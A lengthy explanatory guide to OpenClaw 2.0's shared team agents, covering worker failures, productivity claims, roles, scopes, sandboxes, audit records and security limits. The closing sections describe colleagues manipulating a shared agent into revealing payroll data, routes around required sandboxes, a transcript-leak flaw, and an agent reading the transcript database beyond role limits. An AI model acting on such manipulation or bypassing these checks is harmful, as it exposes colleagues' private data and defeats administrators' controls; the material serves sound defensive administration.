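Costs can also grow when an agent delegates work. If the agent on Eva's worker opens a separate session to check the invoices, the Gateway rents another machine with the same profile. OpenClaw's documentation describes this as automatic, so asking an agent to split a job into ten sessions could mean renting ten more machines.

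### What survives when a machine dies

If Eva's worker fails two hours into its three-hour job, the transcript is safe because the Gateway saves each message and tool result as it is completed. At most, the last message is missing, even if part of it had appeared on the screen.

The files are less safe. The Gateway collects them at the end of each turn, and this first turn never finished, so everything the agent wrote during those two hours is lost unless it also pushed the files to GitHub. Files can also be lost when a worker reaches its total lifetime in the middle of a turn. Clean stops, including suspension, save the files first, but the user is responsible for making sure a long job reaches one in time.

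This leaves the transcript more up to date than the files. It may show that the agent created a table of postage prices that isn't on the replacement machine. The model works from the transcript, so it could carry on as if the table existed. After a failure, Eva should ask the agent to check which files are there before it continues. Splitting long jobs into several turns is safer because the Gateway collects the files after each turn.

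OpenClaw doesn't repeat an interrupted command automatically. It often can't determine whether the command had already taken effect, and repeating one that sends an email or places an order could do harm, so Eva has to decide whether to try again. OpenClaw's notes for v2026.9.1 list a fix that lets users restart a failed session from the chat. By December, users could do this by sending another message once OpenClaw had cleaned up the old machine.

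The replacement also needs the original commit, because the Gateway stores only the agent's changes when a session began from GitHub. If the shop has deleted the repository or lost access to it, OpenClaw may be unable to restore the project.

Paired devices work differently because they often reconnect after going offline. If someone unplugs the office Mac, Chen's session waits for it to reconnect, and its files stay in place. Chen can also continue on the Gateway, but he loses any changes the Gateway hasn't collected. The Mac may still be running the old work, so the Gateway cancels its credentials and rejects its results to keep that work from interfering with the session when the Mac reconnects.

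OpenClaw archives or deletes a session with an active worker only after it has saved the files and shut the machine down safely. If a broken worker makes this impossible, an administrator can force the worker to shut down, which discards anything the Gateway hasn't collected.

Restarting the Gateway interrupts the current turn, but the cloud worker stays in place and the session can continue afterwards. Losing the Gateway's disk is much more serious, because the disk holds the transcripts, the model credentials and every accepted change. A backup has to include the database and the stored repository files, because OpenClaw needs both to restore a cloud session.

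## What is "multiplayer coding", and does it make teams faster?

"Multiplayer coding" is Peter Steinberger's name for writing software as a team through one shared agent. He calls it a "game changer" for how his team builds OpenClaw, but gives no figures. Sharing an agent probably saves people from explaining the same task twice, but the few studies of people sharing an AI don't settle whether it makes a whole team faster.

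### One agent for the whole team

InfoQ quotes Steinberger describing the team's installation at team.openclaw.ai as a "shared agent that knows what everyone's working on and orchestrates it all". He says local harnesses "feel like relics of the past" after the team's two-month move there.

The similar phrase "'multiplayer' AI coding" comes from a VentureBeat headline, not from him. The headline appears in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (2026).

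Teammates who share an agent can use a separate session for each task and move between them. OpenClaw's *Live Demo* (2026), a podcast episode from 19 August, showed a shared Gateway called RoboClaw on which teammates could see, share and take over each other's sessions.

An agent with tools for reading and searching other sessions can learn about the work in them. OpenClaw says that since v2026.9.2 these tools also cover other agents' conversations unless someone narrows the settings. If Ben asks the agent to change the web shop's invoices, it could find that Chen is already changing them in another session. This suits only a team whose members are all allowed to know about each other's work. In *State of the Claw*, Steinberger recommended that a team agent know only what the team is authorised to access.

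### The "meat proxy" and the promised gains

OpenClaw (2026) lists "ending the 'meat proxy' workflow" as a topic of its 2 September podcast episode. A meat proxy is a person who passes text between an agent and a colleague.

Suppose Ana's agent runs on her laptop and Ben wants to know whether it has checked the postage on orders from abroad. He asks Ana in Slack, and she pastes his question into her agent, then pastes the answer back to him. Any follow-up question also has to wait for Ana, and she may leave out a detail that matters. In a shared session, Ben can read what the agent has checked and, if the sharing setting allows it, ask the agent himself.

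The most convincing argument for sharing is that Chen can take over the work without depending on Ana's memory of it, though he still has to read enough of the transcript to understand what happened.

The OpenClaw team also talks about team-wide skills and distributed computing. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. If Chen writes one for testing postage prices, his colleagues' sessions can use it too. But OpenClaw can load skills from a project's folder, so developers with separate agents could also share skills through the code repository.

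Extra machines don't require a shared agent either. If Ana ran ten cloud sessions alone, she might finish much sooner, but the speedup would come from the machines. Steinberger praises "infinite compute" in the same sentence as multiplayer coding, so we can't tell from his account how much each contributed.

### What OpenClaw's output shows

The best numerical support for Steinberger comes from the seven weeks before version 2.0, when the team was moving to its shared agent. OpenClaw merged about as many pull requests in those weeks as in the previous 230 days, so the daily rate rose almost fivefold.

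But the team was also growing, and OpenClaw itself gives this as the reason development sped up while releases stopped. The same pull request total includes work by people outside the core team, who were most of the release's contributors and probably never used team.openclaw.ai.

Later releases were large too:

| Release | Pull requests | Contributors | Pull requests per contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
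| v2026.8.2 | 784 | 134 | 5.9 |
| v2026.9.1 | 1,186 | 281 | 4.2 |
| v2026.9.2 | 1,245 | 232 | 5.4 |

For comparison, NewReleases' *2026.6.9 beta.1* gives 375 merged pull requests for a test version from June, before the team adopted the shared agent. These totals are per release, not per week, and releases came out much more often before 2.0, so the difference doesn't show that output had doubled or tripled by September. A smaller total that built up over a few days could mean faster work than a larger one that took weeks.

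The amount of work in a release also depends on what the maintainers choose to include, so it isn't a reliable measure of developers' productivity. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) lists 34 pull requests in v2026.11.3, released on 10 November, which is 97% fewer than in v2026.9.2.

Even the count for a single release can change. Another copy of the v2026.9.1 notes from OpenClaw gives 922 pull requests and 241 contributors.

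Better models also complicate the comparison. OpenClaw added support for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in v2026.9.2. If a developer's agent finishes more tasks after switching to a stronger model, the total will rise even if no one shares a session.

A fair test would give developers the same models and machines, then randomly assign similar tasks to shared or separate sessions. Unlike a count of pull requests, it would measure how long each task took to reach a working result, how many hours people spent on it and how much of the code needed repair later.

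Independent reports so far don't show whether sharing sessions saves time. The early user reactions in InfoQ's article are about whether upgrades worked. One team's enthusiasm is weak evidence about other teams, because results from coding agents vary widely. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites a McKinsey study from August 2026 in which 25% of organisations at least doubled their productivity, while 30% became less productive.

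### Studies of people sharing an AI

The most relevant experiment, *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026), compared a shared AI with a personal one, using 20 computer science students in ten pairs. Each student worked with a partner and one shared AI, with a partner while each had a personal AI, and alone with an AI. They had 17 minutes for each programming problem, which had three subtasks.

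| | Partner, shared AI | Partner, personal AIs | Alone with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks completed, on average | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Code written by the AI | 1.4% | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| How disruptive the AI felt (out of 7) | 2.7 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Feeling of responsibility for understanding its suggestions (out of 7) | 6.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The differences in completed subtasks weren't statistically significant, so the study isn't evidence that sharing made the students faster. Sharing looks worse if the aim is to get the most done, because two students working separately on different problems might have completed more than twice as much as a pair. A pair completed about 1.5 subtasks together, while a student working alone completed 1.7.

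Sharing one AI worked better than giving each partner their own. Students found the shared AI much less disruptive, and they used or discussed 67% of its suggestions, compared with 45% for the personal AIs. One participant said that with personal AIs, partners had different information and weren't working towards a shared goal. This supports OpenClaw's idea of keeping context in one place, at least for people already working on the same problem.

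The study's AI was much less independent than an OpenClaw agent, though. It mainly gave hints and tried not to reveal the solution too early, because the students were there to learn. The OpenClaw developers hand whole tasks to their agents and may do something else while the agents work. A 17-minute exercise also can't show the benefit of handing over a bug after working on it all afternoon, when a shared transcript should help most.

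Other research covers how people share AI, but little of it addresses speed. *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026) describes an earlier system, CoPrompt, that let people see each other's prompts while they wrote code for data analysis. The system helped them understand how their colleagues worked. The paper adds that researchers know little about the effects of sharing more or less of this information.

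When several agents edit the same code in parallel, their changes can look fine separately but not work together. *AgentRoom* (2026) reports that an earlier system, CodeCRDT, had such conflicts in 5–10% of cases. CodeCRDT made some tasks 21% faster and others 39% slower. In AgentRoom, agents announce which files they are working on before editing them, and the main tests produced no such conflicts.

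This makes Steinberger's point about orchestration more plausible. A shared agent that detects two people changing the invoices could prevent a lot of wasted work. But AgentRoom coordinates agents rather than people, and its experiments focused on preventing failures, not saving time.

### What sharing can cost

When several people direct an agent, their instructions can conflict. Chen may want the agent to fix the postage calculation with as few changes as possible, while Ben wants it to rewrite all of it so that the invoices use the same code. If both send messages during the same turn, the agent has to follow one request, combine the two badly, or stop and ask.

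*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested how well 26 models handle situations like this. Most models learn from conversations with a single user, and the chat formats in the study had only one user role, so the researchers put everyone's messages into that role and labelled each with its sender. In one test, simulated employees with different levels of authority gave instructions, and the model had to decide which to follow, then carry those out.

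Nearly all the models were less accurate when employees gave conflicting instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when the employees agreed, but 86.8% when they didn't. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 82.0% for Qwen3.5-397B, and from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, the best model overall. These are modest losses for the stronger models, and newer ones may do better. However, the test had a rule about whose instructions took priority. If Ben and Chen have equal standing, there is no correct answer for the agent to find, and they need to talk to each other.

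The models did worse at coordinating people who each knew something different. They had to schedule a meeting by asking simulated colleagues when they were free, and even GLM-5.3 succeeded only 80.1% of the time. With larger groups, the models succeeded less often and took more turns. Some chose a time before everyone had replied. A coding agent could make a similar mistake by starting work after hearing from Chen but before hearing from Ben, who knows about a customer whose orders don't fit the plan.

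A shared session can also fill up, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and everyone's questions, corrections and test results count toward that limit. Even messages between colleagues that the agent doesn't answer count. When OpenClaw compacts the history, it may lose a detail that one person needs. Side conversations and separate sessions help, but colleagues may miss what happens in them.

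Shared sessions may also make it less clear who should check the agent's work. In the student experiment, sharing made people feel more responsible, partly because they knew their partner could see their prompts, but those partners were working at the same time. If Ana hands a session to Chen in the evening, she may expect him to check the code, while he assumes she already has. Naming an owner helps only if the team has agreed what the owner must do.

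Shared material can have the same problem. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025), teams treated the profiles people wrote for the AI as personal, but the agents and their output as shared. If a coding team does the same, everyone may use a shared skill for testing postage, but nobody may feel responsible for updating it when prices change.

### Shared sessions in other coding tools

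Other tools also let colleagues see or join an agent's work. The closest to OpenClaw is Warp, a terminal program with its own coding agent.

| Tool | What a colleague can do | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Read a session, suggest or send messages, take over as owner | Needs a personal sign-in on the same Gateway |
| Warp | Watch, send instructions and approve commands | Needs access to the shared session |
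| Cursor | Read the conversation, code changes and other results | An administrator must allow teammates to continue the work |
| Claude Code | Read a session through a shared link | Continuing a cloud session in a terminal creates a separate copy |

Warp's *Agent Session Sharing* works with Warp's own agent and agents from other companies. Colleagues can join live or return to the session later, from the Warp app, a browser or a phone. Warp's *Remote Control* lets a user publish a session with one click and send the link to teammates, who can redirect the agent without being at the original computer.

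Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, is more restrictive. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which records changes to Cursor's documentation on 21 July, a teammate who opens a shared cloud agent also needs their own access to its code repository. Sharing is read-only by default.

Some Cursor users want more than that. One user on Cursor's forum considered building a separate interface just so teammates could send the agent further instructions (*Can't Share Cloud Agent with Team Members*). A user in another thread asked for something like a real-time Google Doc and pointed to an open-source tool from the software company Databricks (*Shared live agent memory for teammates on the same project*). These requests show that OpenClaw's developers aren't alone in wanting shared sessions, but not that shared sessions make work faster.

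Claude Code users can start several cloud sessions in parallel and share them with teammates. Anthropic describes the handoff for command-line users as "one-way". They can bring a cloud session into their terminal, but can't send an existing terminal session to the cloud. The terminal gets its own copy, so new work there doesn't appear in the cloud session. Desktop app users, however, can move a local session to the cloud.

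Claude Code can also share the results of a session without sharing the session. The Decoder's *Anthropic brings artifacts to Claude Code* describes web pages that the agent creates from its work and updates at the same address when something changes. They are private by default, and only members of the same organisation can see them. A manager who just wants to know whether the postage bug is fixed may find a page like this more useful than a transcript with three hours of test results.

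## How does OpenClaw decide who may do what?

OpenClaw makes up to four checks. It identifies the person, works out which permissions their connection has, removes any that their role doesn't allow, and then applies the session's limits. The role check is off until an administrator configures it.

Suppose the web shop hires Farah, a freelance tester, for two weeks to check refunds. She needs to run tests with the agent, but Eva, the administrator, doesn't want her to change colleagues' sessions or the Gateway's settings.

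### Identifying the person

A shared Gateway can rely on another service to identify people. This is usually Tailscale, which connects a company's devices in a private network; Cloudflare Access, which puts a sign-in page in front of a web app; or another trusted proxy, a server that every request passes through before reaching the Gateway.

OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth*, in a copy from 12 October, describes how this works. Farah opens the Control UI's address and signs in through the proxy. The proxy then forwards her request with her email address in a header, a line of information attached to the request. The Gateway checks that the request came from a proxy address Eva has listed and that the email address is on Eva's list of allowed users. If that list is empty, the Gateway admits everyone the proxy lets through.

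The Gateway accepts whatever the proxy puts in the header. If the proxy passed on a header that Farah had written herself, she could enter Eva's address and be signed in as Eva. The proxy therefore has to overwrite any such header a user sends, and a firewall should block every other route to the Gateway. OpenClaw's built-in security audit marks this kind of sign-in as a critical finding even when the setup is correct, to remind administrators how much depends on the proxy.

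Trusted proxies already worked before 2.0. Version 2.0 added lasting profiles for people on shared Gateways and let administrators grant permissions to a verified identity, according to the security notes for OpenClaw v2026.8.1.

A shared token or password doesn't identify anyone, so a connection that uses one has no personal permissions and no role. The Gateway treats anyone who connects this way as a trusted operator. If Eva gave Farah the shared password, none of the limits on Farah's role would apply when she used it.

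### What the connection may do

An operator scope is a permission that a connection to the Gateway holds. These are the main ones in OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, in a copy from 30 October:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `operator.read` | Read sessions, logs, lists and audit records |
| `operator.write` | Everything in `operator.read`, plus sending messages, calling tools and passing ordinary commands to connected devices |
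| `operator.admin` | Everything, including settings and updates |
| `operator.approvals` | Answer the agent's requests for permission |
| `operator.pairing` | Manage the pairing of devices |
| `operator.sessions.read` | Read visible sessions, without the rest of `operator.read` |
| `operator.sessions.write` | Also start sessions and continue one's own |

The last two scopes were probably added after 2.0. A July copy of OpenClaw's page lists six scopes, and OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* lists eight as of 9 September, none of them for sessions alone. The October page lists ten. Before the session scopes existed, Farah would have needed `operator.write` just to send the agent a message, and that scope would also have let her call the Gateway's tools directly.

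A connection can get scopes from the browser and from the person signing in. Farah's browser has its own identity, and someone has to approve it the first time it connects, unless Eva has turned on automatic approval. The Gateway saves the scopes approved for that browser. Eva can also grant scopes to Farah's email address, and the Gateway adds them to the connection each time Farah signs in. These added scopes last only for that connection, so if Eva gets her administrator access this way and signs in on Ben's laptop, the laptop doesn't keep it.

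The Gateway adds the two sets together, then removes anything that the proxy or Farah's role doesn't allow:

effective scopes = (device scopes ∪ personal grants) ∩ proxy limit ∩ role limit

Here ∪ means scopes in either set, and ∩ means scopes allowed by both. The proxy limit is optional, and the role limit applies only if Eva has configured roles.

The scope a request needs can depend on its contents. Chen can send an ordinary message with `operator.write`, but he needs `operator.admin` if the message is a command to change the Gateway's settings. The Gateway refuses any type of request that its developers haven't assigned a scope.

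### A role can only take permissions away

A named role is a set of limits that an administrator assigns to a person. It can never add a scope that the connection didn't already have:

| The connection has | The role allows | The person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Read | Read |
| Admin | Write | Write |
| Read | Write | Read |
| Nothing | Admin | Nothing |

The first two rows work because broader scopes include narrower ones. Someone with write access can also read, so a read-only role leaves them with read access instead of no access.

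OpenClaw added roles in v2026.8.1. If Eva leaves them out of the configuration, the Gateway controls access using scopes and each session's sharing settings. If she turns them on, she must choose a default role for anyone who isn't assigned one. When security matters, OpenClaw recommends a default role that allows nothing.

By late October, Eva could also assign roles by GitHub login, even before a person first signed in. A role she assigns directly takes priority over one based on a GitHub login, and the default role applies only if the person has neither.

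Eva should give herself a role that allows `operator.admin` before she turns roles on. Otherwise she would get the default role like everyone else, and her administrator grant would have no effect.

### Access to other people's sessions

Each role also has one of four levels of access to sessions that other people created.

| Level | What the person can do in a colleague's session |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing: the session doesn't appear in their lists |
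| View | Read it |
| Suggest | Read it and propose messages |
| Write | Read it and send messages to the agent |

People keep access to their own sessions at every level. At "none", the Gateway also hides the total cost of everyone's usage, because the figure could include sessions the person isn't supposed to know about.

The session's sharing setting still applies alongside a person's role, and the stricter of the two sets the limit. If Farah's role grants "view", she can only read a Shared session. Chen can only read a Read-only session, even if his role grants "write". Drafts stay hidden from both. An invitation to a particular session can raise "view" or "suggest" access for that session, but someone with only the session scopes still can't write there.

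### The maintainer and the guest

The October documentation includes an example with two roles. The agent in it is called RoboClaw.

| | Maintainer | Guest |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's sessions | Write | View |
| Agents | RoboClaw | RoboClaw |
| Scopes | Read, write, approvals | Session read, session write |
| New sessions | Run wherever the agent normally runs | Must run in a sandbox |

Suppose Chen is a maintainer and his login grants him `operator.admin`. His role limits him to reading, writing and answering approval requests, so he can work in Ana's session but can't change the Gateway's settings.

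Farah is a guest, and her login grants her `operator.write`. The role leaves her with only the two session scopes. She can still do quite a lot:

- start sessions with RoboClaw and send messages in them
- stop, rename, copy and archive her own sessions
- read Ana's shared session and download the files the agent saved as results there
- publish code from her own sessions through the shop's shared GitHub account

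The last of these may surprise Eva, because it lets a freelancer hired for two weeks propose code under the shop's name when the session is connected to a GitHub repository. Farah can't publish changes to the files that set which automated jobs GitHub runs, because that requires full write access.

She also can't send messages in Ana's session, read the Gateway's logs or call its tools outside a session. She can't delete sessions, even her own, or change who can see a session after she has started it. A person who creates a session normally controls its sharing, but the session scopes don't include that right.

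This fits what Farah was hired to do. If the guest role allowed `operator.write` instead, the "view" level would still keep her from writing in Ana's session, but she could call tools and send commands to connected devices without going through a session. An administrator who set up guests in 2.0 should therefore check whether the guest role still includes `operator.write`.

### Required sandboxes

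A sandbox is a restricted environment that separates the agent's commands and file tools from the rest of the computer. RoboClaw may run directly on the Gateway host when Chen uses it, but every new session Farah starts must run in a sandbox.

All of Farah's sessions share one sandbox. If the shop hires a second freelancer and adds them as a guest, they get their own sandbox with separate files. Both guests can read the agent's main workspace, but neither can write to it, because a writable folder would let one guest leave files for the other's agent to pick up.

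If the sandbox can't start, the session fails rather than running on the Gateway host. Farah can't avoid the sandbox by joining Ana's session either, because her two scopes only let her read it, even if Ana invites her. If the guest role allowed `operator.write` but still required a sandbox, Farah couldn't start a turn in a session that runs directly on the host, even with an invitation.

The sandbox requirement stays with a session permanently. If Eva later makes Farah a maintainer, Farah's new sessions can run on the host, but her old ones stay in the sandbox.

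OpenClaw v2026.8.1 introduced required sandboxes and the separation between guests. According to its release notes, sessions opened by a guest's session didn't get the same separation. The October documentation states that these helper sessions inherit the sandbox requirement and the original guest's identity.

### Limits on agents and models

A role can allow every agent, a list of agents or none. This limit applies to starting and continuing sessions, but not to reading them. If the shop has a second agent for its accounts, Farah can't use it, but at the "view" level she can read its shared sessions, including the results of its tools. Ana and her colleagues should therefore keep sensitive work in drafts.

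A role can also limit which models a person's requests use. By default, this policy allows the main model and the fallbacks configured for a chosen agent. Eva can replace that set with her own list, or exclude a model or a whole family. OpenClaw checks which model a nickname refers to, so Farah can't use one to reach an excluded model. If the policy leaves no usable model, the request fails.

Model limits appear in the October documentation but not in the short September summary of roles, so they may have been added after 2.0. They work only if the program that runs the agent can enforce them exactly. In October, OpenClaw's own runtime could do this, but Codex normally would not run under a model limit. A company that mostly uses Codex would therefore have to choose between Codex and model limits.

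Some model providers offer special access for cybersecurity work. The October documentation covers two such programmes, Blue and Red, and a role must list each one by name to include it. This applies even to an administrator whose role allows every model.

By October, a role could let people start sessions on cloud workers from particular profiles, which otherwise required an administrator. Setting up the profiles remained Eva's job.

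### When permissions change

What happens to people who are already connected depends on what Eva changes. The October documentation describes these cases, assuming the Gateway is set to apply configuration changes while it runs:

| Change | Connection | Work already accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Eva gives Farah another role | Closes immediately | Farah loses her previous access |
| Eva edits what the guest role allows | Guests reconnect | Running work can finish |
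| Eva edits only the role's models | Stays open | Calls to a removed model stop |
| Eva changes the scopes granted to Farah's address | Farah reconnects | The Gateway cancels it |

A queued message must meet both the model limits that applied when it was queued and any limits set since. If Farah queues a request and Eva then allows a more expensive model, Farah's request still can't use it.

Restoring a permission doesn't restart cancelled work. If Eva removes Farah's scopes by mistake and puts them back a minute later, Farah has to send her request again.

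When Farah's two weeks are over, Eva should block her at the proxy as well as on the Gateway's list. OpenClaw warns against relying on that list alone, because an approved device can have another way to sign in. Turning on roles helps, since the Gateway then rejects saved device tokens from people it can't identify.

### Whose model account pays

According to OpenClaw, people who share a Gateway have been able to connect their own model accounts since v2026.9.2 without changing the default for everyone else. For example, Ana could connect her ChatGPT account while Ben uses an Anthropic API key. OpenClaw doesn't accept Claude subscriptions for personal accounts.

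Each person can save several accounts and choose one as the default for new chats. When Ana starts a session, the Gateway selects her default account for it, so Chen's requests in that session can go through her account. Copies of the session keep this selection, but hidden helper sessions don't.

Chen can select one of his own accounts in the model menu after he takes over. He can't select another of Ana's accounts, even if he knows its ID. Colleagues see that the session uses Ana's personal account, but they don't see the account's email address.

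The label shows which account someone selected, and is "not a billing receipt", according to OpenClaw's December documentation. If Ana's account reaches its limit, the Gateway may switch to a shared company account with the same provider. The shop then pays for the rest, so one task can appear on two bills. Sessions that run through Anthropic's Claude command-line program instead stop if the selected account doesn't work.

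Changing Ana's default affects only new sessions. To stop paying for her colleagues' work in existing ones, she has to change the account in each session or revoke the Gateway's access with the provider.

Farah can't add an account under the example guest role, because adding one requires `operator.write`. Unless she connected one earlier, her sessions use the Gateway's account and the shop pays. A personal account wouldn't exempt her from a model limit, because the limit applies no matter who pays.

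The Gateway stores these credentials in its own database, in private records for each person. This keeps colleagues from selecting each other's accounts but doesn't protect the credentials from an administrator or code running under the Gateway's system account.

### What the audit records show

The Gateway keeps a record of what its agents do, separate from the transcripts. OpenClaw's *Audit history*, in a copy from four days before 2.0, already describes four kinds of record:

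| Record | Default | What an administrator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | On | When an agent started and finished, and whether it succeeded |
| Tool use | On | Which tool ran, when, and how it ended |
| Messages | Off | Which channel a message used and whether it arrived |
| Execution identity | Off | Who started a run, and how the Gateway knows |

None of them contains the text of messages, commands or results. If a postage file disappears, Eva can find a run in which the agent used its shell around that time, but she has to open the transcript to see whether the command deleted the file.

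She can learn who started the run only if she turned on execution identity beforehand, because OpenClaw doesn't add this information to records of earlier runs. In August the setting also required a restart, but by 24 November it took effect immediately, according to OpenClaw's *Audit records*. The record shows a code in place of the person's identity, sometimes with a display name.

The Gateway doesn't record a name for a run when it lacks good evidence of who started it. It attaches no name to runs started with a shared password or runs where it can identify only the device. If it combines messages from several people in a chat app into one run, it records the person as unknown. This is less convenient than guessing, but a wrong name would be worse when Eva is trying to find out who caused a problem.

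Anyone with `operator.read` can see these records, not just administrators. In the documented example, that includes maintainers but not guests. Ben could look up when Chen's sessions were running and which tools they used.

Queries return entries from the last 30 days, and according to the August documentation, the main record can hold up to 100,000 entries. Each tool call normally adds two entries, one when it starts and one when it finishes, so about 1,700 calls a day would fill the record within a month. A crash or an overloaded queue can also lose entries, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing happened. OpenClaw says the record isn't a complete archive for legal compliance, and tells companies that need one to send the data to an external system.

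## Why is sharing an agent not a security boundary?

An OpenClaw agent uses the same accounts, files and tools for everyone who shares it. OpenClaw therefore doesn't promise a trust boundary between colleagues, which would stop one person from reading or affecting what belongs to another. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, in a copy from 8 September, one Gateway suits one person or a team whose members trust each other. Roles and sharing settings help such a team avoid accidents, but they won't reliably stop a hostile colleague.

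### The makers' argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent has its own credentials and tools.
2. Anyone who can give the agent instructions can direct what it does with them.
3. So people who share an agent have to trust each other with everything it can do.

At the web shop, Eva connected the agent to the support mailbox and the company's files once, for the whole team. The agent can also run commands on the Gateway's computer. If Ben asks it to find a customer's refund, it opens the mailbox with the shop's account rather than one of Ben's.

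This removes a check that companies normally rely on. When Ben opens the payroll folder himself, the file server checks whether Ben is allowed in. When the agent opens it for him, the server checks the agent's account and cannot detect that Ben made the request. Security engineers call a program like this a "confused deputy", because someone with little authority can get it to use its greater authority for them.

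If Eva told the agent never to show Ben the payroll, the model would have to interpret her rule, and it might still reveal salary information if Ben asked for the average in each department or claimed that she had agreed. OpenClaw writes that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". It advises administrators to assume that people can manipulate the model, and so to limit first who can reach the agent, then what it can do, and to rely on the model's judgement last.

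The second premise is a little too strong for version 2.0, which can check who made a request before the agent acts on it. Farah, the freelance tester, can't use the agent to run commands on the Gateway host if her role requires a sandbox, though Chen can.

The makers answer that such checks cover particular routes, and a security boundary has to cover all of them. By late October, OpenClaw listed several routes that a required sandbox doesn't cover. For example, Code Mode lets an agent write small programs that call its tools, and by default those programs run inside the Gateway's process. Agents that run through another company's command-line program, such as Claude's, use their own tools on the Gateway host. Eva would have to close each of these routes separately before letting in someone she didn't trust with that computer.

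### A session key is not a password

Each session has a session key, an identifier the Gateway uses to find the conversation to load. OpenClaw calls the key "a routing selector, not an authorization token". It works like a shop's order number, which staff can use to find an order but which doesn't prove that a caller placed it.

The developer liyouqi found this out when he tried to serve several tenants (customers whose data must stay separate) from one Gateway. He labelled each tenant with an ID and tightened his prompts and code, which helped in some ordinary cases but didn't fix the underlying problem. After reading OpenClaw's security documentation, he concluded that he had been "trying to force an auth boundary with business logic".

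Giving each person a separate session has the same limit. It keeps Ben's messages out of the text the model receives when Ana writes, so the agent is less likely to mix up their requests. But both sessions use the same mailbox and files. Ben can't see Ana's conversation about a refund, but he can still ask the agent to open the refund email.

OpenClaw normally rejects security reports that treat a session key as a password, but it does fix bugs in its sharing controls. For example, before v2026.9.2, a colleague on a Gateway with roles could read someone else's draft if they knew its session key. OpenClaw fixed that bug, but it doesn't promise that these controls will isolate determined users from one another.

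### Why commands run without approval

By default, an agent can run commands on the Gateway host or a paired device without asking for approval. OpenClaw describes this as an intentional user-experience choice, not a vulnerability. It makes sense for one person, who assigned the agent its job and would soon tire of approving every step. Sandboxing is also off by default.

With the same default, anyone who can message a shared agent may also be able to run programs on the company's computer. Ben doesn't need a password for that computer if the agent will run his commands there.

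Eva can require approvals instead. According to OpenClaw, version 2.0 ties each approval to the exact request, command, session and recipient, which stops the agent from using an old approval for something else. The first valid answer settles the request, whether it comes from a browser or a phone.

An approval request doesn't tell the approver everything a command will do. Suppose the agent asks to run the shop's tests and Chen approves. The tests are programs, and they may load other programs that neither the command nor the request mentions. OpenClaw tries to check local files named directly in a command, but it can't follow every way a programming language might load more code. It therefore describes approvals as guardrails and recommends sandboxes or separate machines where strong protection matters.

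Evidence on how much approvals help is mixed. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Ying and colleagues in which OpenClaw's defenses succeeded 17% of the time without human approval and 19% to 92% of the time with it. The paper came out in May, so these figures don't cover the approval changes in 2.0.

### What agents can read in other sessions

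OpenClaw agents can have session tools, which list, search and read other sessions or send them messages. One setting controls how far the tools reach:

| Setting | Sessions the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| `self` | Only the current one |
| `tree` | The current one and any it started; from the agent's main session, all of that agent's sessions |
| `agent` | All sessions with the same agent |
| `all` | Sessions with every agent on the Gateway |

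Before v2026.9.2, a Gateway defaulted to `agent`, and agents couldn't reach each other's sessions. That release changed the default to `all` and turned on access between agents. Existing restrictions stayed in force, but administrators who had never changed the settings got the wider access when they upgraded.

Suppose the bookkeeper has discussed everyone's pay with the web shop's accounts agent. After the upgrade, the coding agent can search those conversations too. If Ben asks it why a release was late, it could search for Chen's name and find Chen's salary.

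OpenClaw made the change so that agents could cooperate without anyone configuring them first. The release notes begin with a warning to review the settings before upgrading, and state that the change can expose other users' transcripts. The warning is clear enough, but an administrator who doesn't read the notes may never notice the change, because nothing stops working.

The old default, `agent`, wasn't private either. It already let the coding agent reach every session people had with it, including Ana's conversations when Ben was asking. So in 2.0, two colleagues who used the same agent already shared more than the sidebar's list of sessions suggested.

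The session tools remove text that looks like a password or key from what they return, shorten long passages, and leave out tool results unless the agent requests them. These filters would not remove a salary or an address from an ordinary message.

Eva can narrow the access, but some details could catch her out:

- A sandbox limits what the sandboxed agent can read. It doesn't hide that agent's own transcripts from others.
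- Eva can list which agents may reach each other, but an empty list allows every pair. Deleting an agent can empty the list.
- By October, she could let one agent send messages to another without reading its transcripts. The second agent might still reveal private information in its reply.

Incognito sessions stay hidden from these tools at every setting. OpenClaw's security audit command lists agents with unrestricted access, but reports the plain default as information, not a warning.

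The same tools were involved in the February flaw that could leak one user's transcripts into another's session. NVD's *CVE-2026-27004 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the tools as reaching further than some operators intended. OSV lists the flaw as medium severity and describes the fix as adding and enforcing the visibility setting. Seven months later, OpenClaw made the widest value of that setting the default.

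The two decisions are consistent under the rules set by OpenClaw's makers. Operators couldn't properly limit the tools in February but could in September, and the makers assumed that a team sharing a Gateway would usually want its agents to cooperate. But a company that treated the February fix as a promise of privacy would have misunderstood it.

### Does the requester's role limit this access?

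At least since October, the requester's authority has determined which sessions the agent can reach for most requests that people make, according to a 12 October copy of OpenClaw's *Session tools*. If Ben's role hides colleagues' sessions from him, he shouldn't be able to read them by asking the agent. A 21 September copy doesn't mention this rule, so OpenClaw probably added it between those dates. Teams that upgraded to v2026.9.2 when it came out may have had the wider default without this protection.

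The October rule still leaves gaps. Scheduled jobs don't have a person waiting for an answer, and they keep their existing access. If Eva schedules a job that summarises the day's work every evening and posts it where the whole team can read it, the summary could include details from a session that Ben can't open.

When several people have steered a turn, the agent has to name one of them, and that person's authority applies. If Chen adds an instruction while the agent is working in Ben's session, the agent could use Chen's access to read something and put the answer where Ben can read it. Chen may not realise that his message made this possible.

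The rule also covers only the session tools. An agent that can run commands on the Gateway host under the same system account could probably open the transcript database directly. This is unlikely to happen by accident, since Ben would have to know to ask for it or the agent would have to try it on its own. But it shows why a role can't replace a real barrier around the agent's commands.

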